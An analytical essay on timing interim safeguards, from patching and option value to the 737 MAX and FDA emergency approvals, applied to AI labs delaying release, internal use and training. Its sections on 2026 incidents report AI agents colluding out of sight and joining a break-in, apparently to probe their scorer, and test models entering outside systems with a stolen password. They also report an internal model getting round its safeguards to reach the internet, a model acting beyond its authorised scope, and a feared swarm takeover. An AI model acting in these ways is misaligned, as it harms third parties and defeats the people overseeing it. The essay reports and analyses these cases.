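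Safeguard classifiers for AI models have the same difficulty, because they check every request and few are dangerous. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags about 100 harmless requests for each dangerous one it could catch.

Repeated testing helps in the campus model because each test is a new chance to find the infection. But running the same weak classifier more often would add little, because a jailbreak that gets past it once will probably get past it again. A developer would need several safeguards that fail in different ways, or a quick way to correct each one.

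### When to install a patch

A fast measure can do damage of its own. Software patches sometimes break the systems they are supposed to protect, which gives administrators a reason to wait. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this into a rule. An administrator should install a patch as soon as

p_fail × (cost of recovering from a bad patch) + (cost of installing it) ≤ p_breach × (cost of a breach).

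Here p_fail is the chance that the patch is faulty, and p_breach is the chance that leaving the system unpatched leads to a break-in. Over time, p_fail falls because other people install the patch and report any problems, while p_breach rises because more attackers learn to use the flaw.

To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues looked at 136 flaws from 1999 to 2001. Of these, 24 had no patch to assess. The makers later revised or withdrew 20 of the 112 patches for the other flaws, or about 18%. Half of the faulty patches were found within 17.5 days, although one took 500 days. Three of the replacement patches were also faulty.

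Suppose that installing a patch takes one hour of work, recovering from a bad patch takes ten and recovering from a breach takes 200. If the patch has an 18% chance of being faulty, installing it on the day of release takes an expected 0.18 × 10 + 1 = 2.8 hours. Under the rule, installing it at once is the better choice if the chance of a breach is above 2.8 ÷ 200 = 1.4%.

Beattie and colleagues found p_breach very hard to estimate because it varies so much from site to site. They suggested that administrators who could not estimate it should install patches either 10 or 30 days after release, when the discovery of new faults slowed down.

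The rule itself also has a problem. If p_breach is the chance of a break-in by a given day, acting when the two sides become equal does not generally minimize expected harm. Waiting another day is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected harm from a bad patch by more than it raises the expected harm from a breach, and that can stop being true well before the two sides are equal.

The advice to wait 10 days is now mostly outdated for systems that attackers can reach, because when attackers exploit a flaw, they often start within days, or even before the patch exists. The reasoning still holds for systems that are hard to reach and costly to disrupt. In *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*, Ioannidis, Pym and Williams simulated a military and a financial organisation. The military one, which cared less about cost, tended to install network patches as soon as they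 arrived. Both delayed unscheduled patches to users' own machines, where installation was expensive.

Waiting for others to find the faults works only if somebody else goes first, and Beattie and colleagues joked that their advice would be much less effective if everyone followed it. Jenkins, Wolters and Vaniea (2022), in *To Patch, or not To Patch?*, traced how administrators build up knowledge of a patch's faults. They studied 42 web pages and 489 posts and comments about two Microsoft patches from August 2017. Neither patch had any known problems on release. Administrators then reported faults and shared workarounds, and Microsoft issued a correction, which introduced security problems of its own and needed another correction. Jenkins and colleagues chose this case because so much went wrong, so it doesn't show how often patches fail.

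Administrators may also overestimate p_fail. Shostack, who co-wrote the 2002 study, remarked in a mailing-list post about it (*Microsoft and Security*) that people remember bad patches and forget the ones that worked.

### Workarounds and their side effects

Beattie and colleagues left out the option of switching off the vulnerable feature, which is often the only fast measure because a patch may not exist yet. Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017), in *Talos*, measured how long patches took to appear after disclosure for 131 flaws in five open-source programs. Developers released 43% of the patches within a week, but a third took more than 30 days.

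They then checked how often a user could block a flaw by changing a program's settings. Such a workaround existed for only 25.2% of 182 flaws in six programs, and it often disabled more than necessary. One flaw in lighttpd, a web server, affected a single way of logging in, but the only setting that blocked it turned off every kind of login.

Huang and colleagues built Talos, a tool that makes narrower workarounds automatically. It needs to know only which function, or small unit of the program, contains the flaw. It looks for the program's existing error-handling code and makes the function return an error instead of running. In one test, somebody had hidden a backdoor for attackers in the HELP command of ProFTPD, a file server. Talos made that command return an error, so users lost the help text but could still use every other command.

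Talos blocked all 11 real flaws in the researchers' tests, though in three cases the workaround disabled something important. It could protect 75.1% of the functions in five programs, and 71.3% of a sample of 320 workarounds caused only minor loss. Multiplying the two gives 53.5% coverage with only minor loss, about twice the coverage of ordinary settings.

The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 25.2% is a share of real flaws, whereas the 53.5% is a share of functions and is based on the assumption that a flaw is equally likely to be in any of them. The settings figure also depends heavily on two Microsoft programs, Internet Explorer and Office. It was about 14% in the four open-source servers, so Talos may offer a larger improvement there than the averages suggest.

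Side effects like these belong in the break-even sum. If the fast measure itself costs s units a month in lost function, false alarms or damage, acting fast first wins only if

λ[e_f(T_c − T_f) − d(e_c − e_f)] > s(T_c + d − T_f).

In the illustrative example, the left side is 43 and the measure is in place for 14 months, so its side effects must do less than about 3 units of harm a month. For a Talos workaround, d is probably close to zero, since the tool automates most of the work. The decision then depends on whether the flaw would do more harm than losing the feature. The team can often judge this separately for each flaw by testing the workaround and seeing what stops working.

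### When waiting has a value of its own

The calculation so far treats the plan as fixed from the start, but a planner can often learn something by waiting and then choose. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied whether to preserve land or build on it. They showed that an irreversible step should pass a stricter test than a comparison of average costs and benefits. They called the extra value of keeping the choice open **option value**, or quasi-option value.

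Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives option value from a simple model with two periods. A person can build now, build later or never build, and a building is permanent. Benefits in the later period depend on an unknown, θ, which is revealed when that period starts. Write B(1, θ) for the later benefit with the building and B(0, θ) for the benefit without it. A person who waits can pick the better outcome for each θ, so they expect to get E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}], where E is the average over all values of θ. A person who must make the later choice before learning θ can expect only max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}. The option value is the difference between the two. It can't be negative, because a person who learns θ is free to ignore it.

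For example, a company can buy an interim safeguard for 30 units, with no refund. The safeguard has a 50% chance of working and otherwise does nothing. If it works, buying it now prevents 80 units of harm, and buying it in a month prevents 70. The company will find out in a month whether it works.

Buying now is worth 0.5 × 80 − 30 = 10 units on average. If the company waits a month, it buys only if the safeguard works, which is worth 0.5 × (70 − 30) = 20 units on average, so waiting is better by 10 units. Buying in a month regardless would be worth 0.5 × 70 − 30 = 5 units, so the option value, in Fisher's terms, is 20 − 5 = 15 units. Subtracting the 5 units lost on average by starting late leaves the net gain of 10.

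The conclusion depends on both conditions. If the supplier offers a full refund, the company can buy now and return the safeguard if it fails. Buying now is then worth 0.5 × (80 − 30) = 25, which is more than waiting. If no information is coming, waiting is worth only 5 and the company should buy now. If the threat moved so fast that a month's delay gave up more than 30 units of protection instead of 10, buying now would be better even without a refund.

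The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that money spent on controlling climate change may be impossible to recover, but warming during a delay may also be impossible to reverse. Safeguards often present the same problem. An army can't recover the money it spent on armour kits or undo the injuries that soldiers suffered while it waited. The argument for waiting is strongest where only the action is irreversible, as when an AI company publishes a model's parameters, and weak for a patch that an administrator can remove in ten minutes.

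The value of waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds. That assumption fits an administrator who waits for reports about a patch. A team that can learn how attackers respond to a new safeguard only by putting it into use will gain much less by waiting. A small trial may be the best choice for such a team, since it produces information and is easy to reverse.

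Option value may also be small. In a study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD, option value favoured more conservation but affected the decision considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. For safeguards too, better estimates of λ, e_f and d may be more useful than a refined theory of waiting.

### Where averages mislead

The break-even rule uses average harm, but two plans with the same average can carry very different risks. Suppose half of the 10 units of harm a month is routine and the other half is the average harm from a catastrophe, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each month and would do 5,000 units of harm. The fast measure stops all the routine harm but does nothing about the catastrophe, while the complete solution stops 90% of both.

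The fast measure still prevents half the harm on average, so the rule still gives a saving of 43 units. That saving now combines 56.5 units of routine harm prevented with a loss of 13.5 units from the catastrophe, because the complete solution arrives three months later. The chance of a catastrophe in the first 15 months rises from 1.23% to 1.5%. The trade may be acceptable if the organisation could recover from the event, but many decision-makers would refuse it, whatever the average saving, if the event would destroy the organisation or kill a great many people.

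They would probably not learn of the danger from experience, either. There is about a 98.6% chance that no catastrophe happens during the 14 months with only the fast measure, and the measure will then seem to have worked perfectly. An AI safeguard that stops common misuse but not a skilled attacker pursuing a biological weapon could have a similar record. It is safer to calculate the harm from the worst outcomes separately and to set a limit on their probability.

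Often nobody knows that probability. The OECD chapter discusses catastrophes whose size, likelihood and timing are unknown, and suggests that waiting may still help if it brings better information about the odds. This reason for waiting is weaker when the catastrophe could happen in the meantime.

Effectiveness may be just as uncertain. If the fast measure in the illustrative example is equally likely to prevent 10% or 90% of the harm, its average effectiveness is still 0.5 and the average saving is still 43 units. But using it first will either save 99 units or lose 13. The average doesn't make the decision safe, and finding out which case applies would be worth some effort. Vaccine makers can estimate efficacy in a trial, but effectiveness is harder to estimate for a safeguard against people, because attackers look for the cases it misses. A classifier that blocks 90% of the dangerous requests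 in a test set may block far fewer once attackers have had a few weeks to probe it.

People may also take more risks because they feel protected, which economists and safety researchers call **risk compensation**. If exposure rises by a fraction r while the fast measure is in place, the measure's real effectiveness is 1 − (1 + r)(1 − e_f). A measure that would otherwise prevent half the harm prevents only 40% if people expose themselves 20% more, and none if they double their exposure. In the example with a three-month delay, waiting becomes the better plan if exposure rises by more than about 61%.

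When one person's risk affects others, smaller changes in behaviour can matter more. Paltiel and colleagues warned that R could rise from 2.5 to 3.5 if students and staff relaxed precautions such as wearing masks and avoiding crowded rooms. Their worst case combined this rise with 25 infections a week from outside instead of ten, and testing every two days then led to 998 infections instead of 243. They did not measure whether testing makes students careless, so this only indicates how much harm would follow if it did. Daily tests would reduce the worst case to 481 infections but cost about twice as much.

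Risk compensation can also come from the organisation. A company that trusts its new classifier may open a model to many more users or connect it to more systems, which increases the exposure the classifier has to cover. The planner should then use the exposure expected after the safeguard is in place, not the exposure that prompted it.

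## Deciding whether to hold back the exposure

A soldier in Iraq faced roadside bombs whether or not the Army had armour for his vehicle, so armour that stopped half the harm helped him from the first day. An unreleased AI model, however, exposes no outside users to harm. If its developer releases it with a safeguard that stops half the harm, people suffer the other half, which keeping the model private would have prevented.

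The break-even rule fits the soldier's case because it assumes that harm continues until somebody acts. A developer that controls the exposure should instead start from zero harm and ask how much a release would add.

### The harm that an early release adds

Suppose a model released without safeguards would cause 10 units of harm a month, an interim safeguard would prevent half of that, and rivals will offer the same ability in four months. Releasing the model now with the interim safeguard would add 10 × 0.5 × 4 = 20 units of harm over those four months. After that, the developer's model would add little harm, because anyone who wants to misuse the ability could get it from a rival.

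The developer has to set those 20 units against the benefits of early release, such as medical research, office work and defence against attacks. If the benefits are worth b units a month, release does more good than harm only if

b > λ(1 − e_f),

where λ is again the monthly harm without protection and e_f the effectiveness of the interim safeguard. Here the benefits must be worth more than 5 units a month. The length of the lead over rivals has dropped out, because after four months users could get the benefits from a rival too. A longer lead raises the stakes without changing the answer.

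Defensive use complicates this because a security team can use a capable model to find flaws in its own software, and a repaired flaw stays repaired after rivals catch up. The developer may also be able to limit access almost entirely to defenders. Suppose defensive use after a full release would prevent 4 units of harm a month, and that vetted defenders account for 60% of that benefit but only 5% of the misuse.

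| Illustrative choice | Harm added per month | Harm defenders prevent per month | Net effect over four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model private | 0 | 0 | None |
| Release it to everyone | 5 | 4 | 4 more units of harm |
| Release it to vetted defenders | 0.25 | 2.4 | 8.6 fewer units of harm |

Restricted access does best here, although the table leaves out every benefit except defence.

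A better safeguard that is nearly ready strengthens the case for waiting. If one that prevents 90% of the harm is due in two months, releasing now and upgrading later adds 10 units of harm in the first two months and 2 in the next two. Waiting two months avoids the first 10 units but gives up two months of benefits. If the better safeguard will take a year, waiting for it prevents harm mainly in the first four months.

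A developer has incentives to get this calculation wrong, because it collects the revenue from a release while outsiders suffer most of the harm. It may also persuade itself that rivals are about to catch up, since that would make its own release look almost harmless.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

If people already use a product, the decision-maker can still end the exposure by withdrawing it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had that option after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash.

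In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. On 7 November the FAA issued a safety directive that warned of "possible impact with terrain" and pointed crews to existing procedures, according to a House Transportation Committee hearing memo (2019).

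These instructions were an interim safeguard, and airlines kept flying the aircraft while work on a permanent fix continued. The instructions were quick to issue but relied on pilots recognising the fault within seconds. Boeing had evidence that pilots might not do so, which it did not share with the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Pilots moving from the previous 737 also had no simulator training for the new one, only a computer course of about two hours.

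The FAA finished its own risk analysis on 3 December. According to FlightGlobal, it predicted as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a planned fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody corrected the flaw. By Gizmodo Australia's figures, that is one crash every two to three years and 2,920.9 deaths in total, or about 195 per crash. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, later called even this estimate optimistic.

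The FAA did not ground the aircraft. Its engineers began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, according to The Columbian's account of an inspector general's report. In February the FAA's head of aviation safety described the crash to members of Congress as a "one off" and blamed the pilots. FAA managers were still reviewing the engineers' findings when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March, killing 157 people.

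Two days later an FAA engineer drafted a new analysis. It put the risk at more than 13 times the agency's guideline, and an official took it to mean a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to Shepardson. The December estimate implies a chance of about 5% to 8% over the same length of time. At 195 deaths per crash, the expected toll for those 60 days rose from 10 to 15 deaths to nearly 50. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, 2020).

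The directive probably reduced the risk compared with letting pilots fly without instructions, but it left passengers exposed to a known fault. Grounding would have ended that exposure, and many of the passengers could have flown on another type of aircraft. The comparison with grounding matters more because the FAA could have grounded the aircraft at any time.

The length of the wait also mattered, because a regulator who expects a repair within weeks accepts only a few weeks of risk. The investigations eventually identified seven safety issues, and the FAA did not let the aircraft fly again until November 2020, two years after the directive. At the December rate, the chance of another crash in two years was between 49% and 63%. That rate is an average for a fleet Boeing had yet to build, so the chance for the smaller fleet then in service was lower, but still far from negligible.

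The inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes decisions such as groundings, according to HSToday, and the FAA agreed. A threshold set in advance would have helped in December 2018, when officials had an alarming number but apparently no rule for responding to it.

### What a delay of release, internal use or training prevents

An AI company can hold back at three points, and each reduces a different exposure.

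| What the company delays | Exposure it reduces | Exposure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Misuse by outside users | Theft of the model, its own unauthorised actions, its use in building a successor |
| Internal use | Unauthorised actions during the company's work, faster development of a successor | Theft, accidents in training and testing |
| Training | Every danger that depends on the new model's abilities | Dangers from existing models and from rivals |

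The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face belongs in the lower two rows because it happened during a test inside OpenAI, so delaying public release would not have prevented it. METR's independent investigation that August found that about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the program scoring their test worked.

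The damage was small, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Amodei heads a company that competes with OpenAI and gives no calculation for this forecast, but he does not treat the problem as OpenAI's alone.

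Anthropic had similar accidents. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company disclosed in its filing for a share listing that four of its models had reached real computer systems during security tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An error had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, and read someone's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight. Google and Meta also disclosed that models under test had broken into other companies' systems, according to KTVU.

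Keeping these models unreleased did not protect the people whose systems they entered. A developer that starts its estimate of exposure at zero should therefore count only outside users as unexposed.

### Delays of release in 2026

Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026. It gave Mythos Preview to a limited number of outside partners and kept it from the general public until June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing this, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The same article reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. So limiting access does not prevent all misuse, and a planner should include a leak in the estimate.

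Fortune (2026) reports that the US government made Anthropic suspend the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. The government also had OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split the model into restricted tiers after officials decided that it had similar abilities.

OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 after rating it "Critical" for cyberattacks, and it divided access by function. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the version for ordinary users refuses advanced cyberattack requests, and that only a small group of testers can use the full cyber functions. This resembles the last row of the table of illustrative choices, except that the public version contains the same underlying abilities, so the protection depends on whether the model reliably refuses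 those requests.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. Misuse was not the main concern. A classifier that screens users' requests would have done little to prevent this problem, since the model could respond to a harmless request by doing something its user never asked for.

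In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which had fallen short of the company's standard. He did not name the models in the passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had released updates to Mythos and Fable on 9 November, so the pause evidently did not cover everything.

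### Delays of internal use and training

Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It is experimenting with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt from the wait.

The wait is meant to address AI's growing role in building its successors. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. METR is an outside group, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

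A fourteen-day wait will probably not slow research much. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, and each one makes research 20% faster than the last. The wait keeps the newest model out of capability research for about 15% of the time, but researchers still have the previous model then, so overall progress falls by less than 3%. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei presents the wait as a small first step and wants legislation to require a longer one.

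OpenAI paused training after its own accidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company meanwhile isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network limits and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The company also told its teams to pause any activity that triggers a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

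OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Despite these standards, an internal model got around its safeguards in September and reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI again suspended training of its most powerful models.

Anthropic imposed its delay before the model existed, moving the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027, by at least six weeks. Johnson's article describes this as a six-week delay in releasing a model, but the passage of the essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) makes clear that the delay applies to pretraining. Its aim was better protection against theft and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and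 that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

According to Mathur, Anthropic says it has used the delay to set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and that it has repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. The number of repairs and the length of and reasons for the delay all come from Anthropic itself, and the durations and costs of OpenAI's pauses come from OpenAI. The number of repaired issues is a poor measure of how hard the model would now be to steal, because one remaining flaw may be enough.

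### What the time is worth

The main argument for delay is that defenders need time. Owners install about 9% of available patches within 14 days, 25% within six weeks and 57% within four months, according to Lohn and Jackson's formula for patch installation. If Mythos Preview found flaws for its partners in its first days, owners could have patched perhaps half of the affected systems during a four-month hold, before the public had the model. A six-week hold would have protected about half as many. This assumes that the patches were ready at once, so the true shares are smaller.

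A delay can also be measured by how much models improve during it. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, a six-week delay postpones an increase of about 27% in that length. If it doubles every 89 days, METR's faster estimate, the delay postpones an increase of 39%. That is worthwhile for a safeguard that is almost ready, but makes little difference to one that needs another 18 months.

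Time also helps developers only if they can use it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone significantly, so there was little to study. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. No company has yet delayed anything for that long.

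### The case against delaying release

The most developed objection comes from people who worry about AI at least as much as the companies do. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Inside the company, a model that can do AI research helps build its successor, which helps build the next. If an early model in that chain has harmful goals, it may pass them on, and it may be too late to intervene by the time anyone tests a much more powerful descendant for release.

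Delaying release does nothing about that chain, and it widens the gap between the models a company uses and the models everyone else can examine. Fewer people understand what AI can do, and a small group has sole use of the most powerful systems. The public may also face a larger jump in capability when the company releases a model.

The size of that jump depends on how the company delays. If abilities double every four months and a company releases each model four months late, outsiders still see abilities double every four months. If it releases nothing for a year and then releases its latest model, outsiders see an eightfold increase at once. A steady delay therefore avoids most of this problem, though the gap between insiders and outsiders remains.

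Holding back a model also means learning less from its use, and this loss is harder to avoid. Public use reveals dangers that a company's own tests miss, and it lets more defenders prepare. AI Futures Notes guesses that giving access only to a few chosen partners loses most of these benefits. This is plausible for misuse, since a company learns how attackers get past a classifier partly by letting them try. The argument seems weaker for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI learned a good deal from a model it had not released.

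AI Futures Notes concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but calls the effect unclear over one to five years and probably bad in the longer term. It says biological weapons probably favour the attacker more than cyberattacks do, but a model can refuse to help with them without hampering many defenders, whereas refusing to help with cyberattacks also blocks people trying to repair security flaws. It tentatively argued that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the risk of catastrophe from a model at that level was low.

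What a company should delay depends on which danger is greatest. If it mainly fears misuse by strangers, it should delay release. If it mainly fears its own agents, or a runaway process of AI building AI, it should delay internal use or training, and delaying release alone could make matters worse. Anthropic's measures of November 2026 cover all three, which partly answers the objection.

### Rivals and cost

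A delay also hurts the company that makes it. Anthropic told investors that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, given how closely US companies follow one another. If a rival's model or an open-weight one offers the same ability the next day, the company takes the full commercial loss and prevents almost no misuse.

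RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, turns this into an argument against stopping alone. Suppose a careful company believes there is an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a less careful rival does. Stopping would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The argument is valid if the numbers are right, but each company is likely to think it is the careful one. The argument also assumes that the rival's speed is fixed. If the careful company's progress makes the rival hurry, continuing also loses some of those 20 points.

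Amodei (2026) hopes for the opposite effect, in which rivals copy good practice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* says that other companies become more interested in a safety practice once job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it. This may well happen with practices that are easy to adopt, but there is less evidence that it works for burdensome delays. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents at OpenAI, so they do not show that Anthropic's restraint had spread.

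Rivals matter much less when the risk is an accident inside a company. A rival having an equally capable model does not make a company's own agents any less likely to break into somebody's computers, so a company with no lead can still prevent harm by pausing a dangerous training run.

### The revised pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised not to release any model it judged too risky until it had sufficient safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. It made this promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic also promised in the policy to define the next level of danger, including its warning signs, before training a model at the level below.

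In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection without having published detailed warning signs for the fourth. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company added that its current policy included thresholds for the fourth level.

The February 2026 rewrite went further. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

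There is a reasonable argument for this change. The harm that a release adds through misuse is proportional to the company's lead, so with no lead it is close to zero. But the new condition makes less sense for accidents in training and testing, which a company can prevent whatever its rivals do. It also lets the company judge its own lead. And if two equal companies both follow the rule, neither pauses, even if each would prefer that both paused.

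Anthropic still delayed its training run nine months after the weaker pledge, when, by Amodei's account, leads in the industry were short. However, the company could have gone ahead without breaking a promise.

### Critics who find the delays too small or self-serving

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to proceed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably speak out if the announcement were false.

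The share listing gives some evidence on both sides. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing, as a risk to investors. A false statement in such a filing carries legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes there was some delay. But the essay came out 11 days after the shares began trading, and they closed 15.9% higher the day it was published, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss, though the rise may owe little to the essay, since index funds had to buy the shares that day.

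Critics said that safety warnings serve a company's interests even before these delays. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and judged the company's leaders sincere. But their sincerity doesn't establish whether a delay is long enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of Amodei's proposals, yet considers even the best safety practice Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate" for the systems it is racing to build.

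Verification is the easier of these complaints to address. Anthropic has given METR and other outside evaluators access to its models similar to what employees have. These evaluators could confirm when a training run was due to start, when it did start, and whether anyone used a new model for capability research during the 14 days. Tech Trenches points out that the essay does not give anyone that job. A company that wants credit for a delay could publish the planned date and the conditions for proceeding before the delay begins, so outsiders can compare them with what it does.

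## Setting the minimum test a fast measure must pass

A developer that publishes its conditions for ending a delay must decide how good a safeguard has to be before going ahead. Armies, drug regulators and software teams face the same decision when they want to use something early. The decision requires both a benefit test, which checks whether the measure reduces the threat enough to be worth having, and a harm test, which checks whether the measure itself injures people, breaks systems or misleads those who rely on it.

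### Why the harm test is harder to relax

A mistake about a measure's benefit usually does less harm than a fault in the measure itself. If an armour kit stops a quarter of injuries instead of the expected half, soldiers are still better off than with no kit. A fault can leave people worse off than before, and it can affect everyone who receives the measure, including the many whom the threat would never have reached.

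Suppose a disease will seriously harm 100 of every 100,000 people this year, and doctors plan to give everyone a drug that they expect to prevent half of those cases. If the drug is only half as effective as they expect, it still prevents 25 cases. But if it causes an equally serious side effect in one person in 1,000, it harms 100 people and protects at most 50.

Ruling out rare side effects also takes a lot of people. If none of the n people who take a drug has a particular side effect, the true rate p could still be as high as roughly 3/n, the value at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. A trial of 300 people can therefore rule out only side effects more common than about 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 people.

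### Emergency use and full approval

US drug law sets a much lower test of benefit in an emergency than for full approval, which has required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness since 1962. FDA (2020) quotes the emergency standard in a letter revoking an authorisation granted under it.

| | Emergency use authorisation | Full approval of a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | It is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective | Substantial evidence that the drug has the effect its maker claims |
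| Harm | Known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks | Adequate tests show that the drug is safe for its intended use |
| Controlled trials | Considered if available | Required |

The emergency standard also requires that no adequate approved alternative be available. It sets no fixed limit on harm, because the acceptable risk depends on the product's likely benefit.

The standard "may be effective" was too loose for vaccines that governments planned to give to hundreds of millions of healthy people. In its June 2020 guidance, the FDA asked for an efficacy of at least 50% in a placebo-controlled trial, with the lower end of the confidence interval (the range of values consistent with the data) above 30%. The 50% threshold is close to the efficacy that a quick one-dose vaccine with lasting protection needed in the model by Paltiel and colleagues.

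The condition on the lower end of the interval stops a weak vaccine from passing by luck in a small trial. With a 95% interval and two groups of equal size, a vaccine that scores exactly 50% needs roughly 150 cases of disease in the trial to meet this condition, while one that scores 90% needs only about a dozen. A very good measure can therefore pass a strict benefit test quickly, and the test mainly delays mediocre ones.

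Adding volunteers could not shorten the test for harm in the same way, because some side effects take weeks to appear. In October 2020 the FDA asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose. The Pfizer-BioNTech trial recorded 8 Covid-19 cases in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95%, and the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 11 December. Full approval came in August 2021. The main concession to speed was the shorter follow-up, since the trial was the kind required for full approval.

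### Antibody tests and hydroxychloroquine

The FDA had been far less strict that spring. Antibody tests look for signs of past infection in the blood. On 16 March 2020 the agency let companies sell them for COVID-19 without its review, within certain limits. Within two weeks 37 makers had told the FDA of their plans, and by the end of April 164 had, according to Fierce Biotech. Many of the tests did not work well, as two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, conceded in an article covered by CNN's *FDA moved too fast to authorize coronavirus antibody tests* (2021).

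A false positive on a blood test for past infection can persuade people that they are immune. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have had the virus, and a test detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It gives 45 correct positive results and about 48 false ones. If a product only provides information, failing the benefit test largely means failing the harm test too.

In May the FDA tightened the policy and recommended performance thresholds, CNBC reported. In *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, Shah and Shuren presented each step the agency had taken on testing as carefully balancing risks and benefits. But nine months later, Shuren and Stenzel called the March policy "flawed" and wrote that, with hindsight, they would not have allowed sales without review even within the original limits, according to the trade magazine MD+DI. By then the FDA had removed 225 tests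 from its list for falling short of its standards, warned 15 companies and put 88 foreign ones on an import inspection list, Quartz reports.

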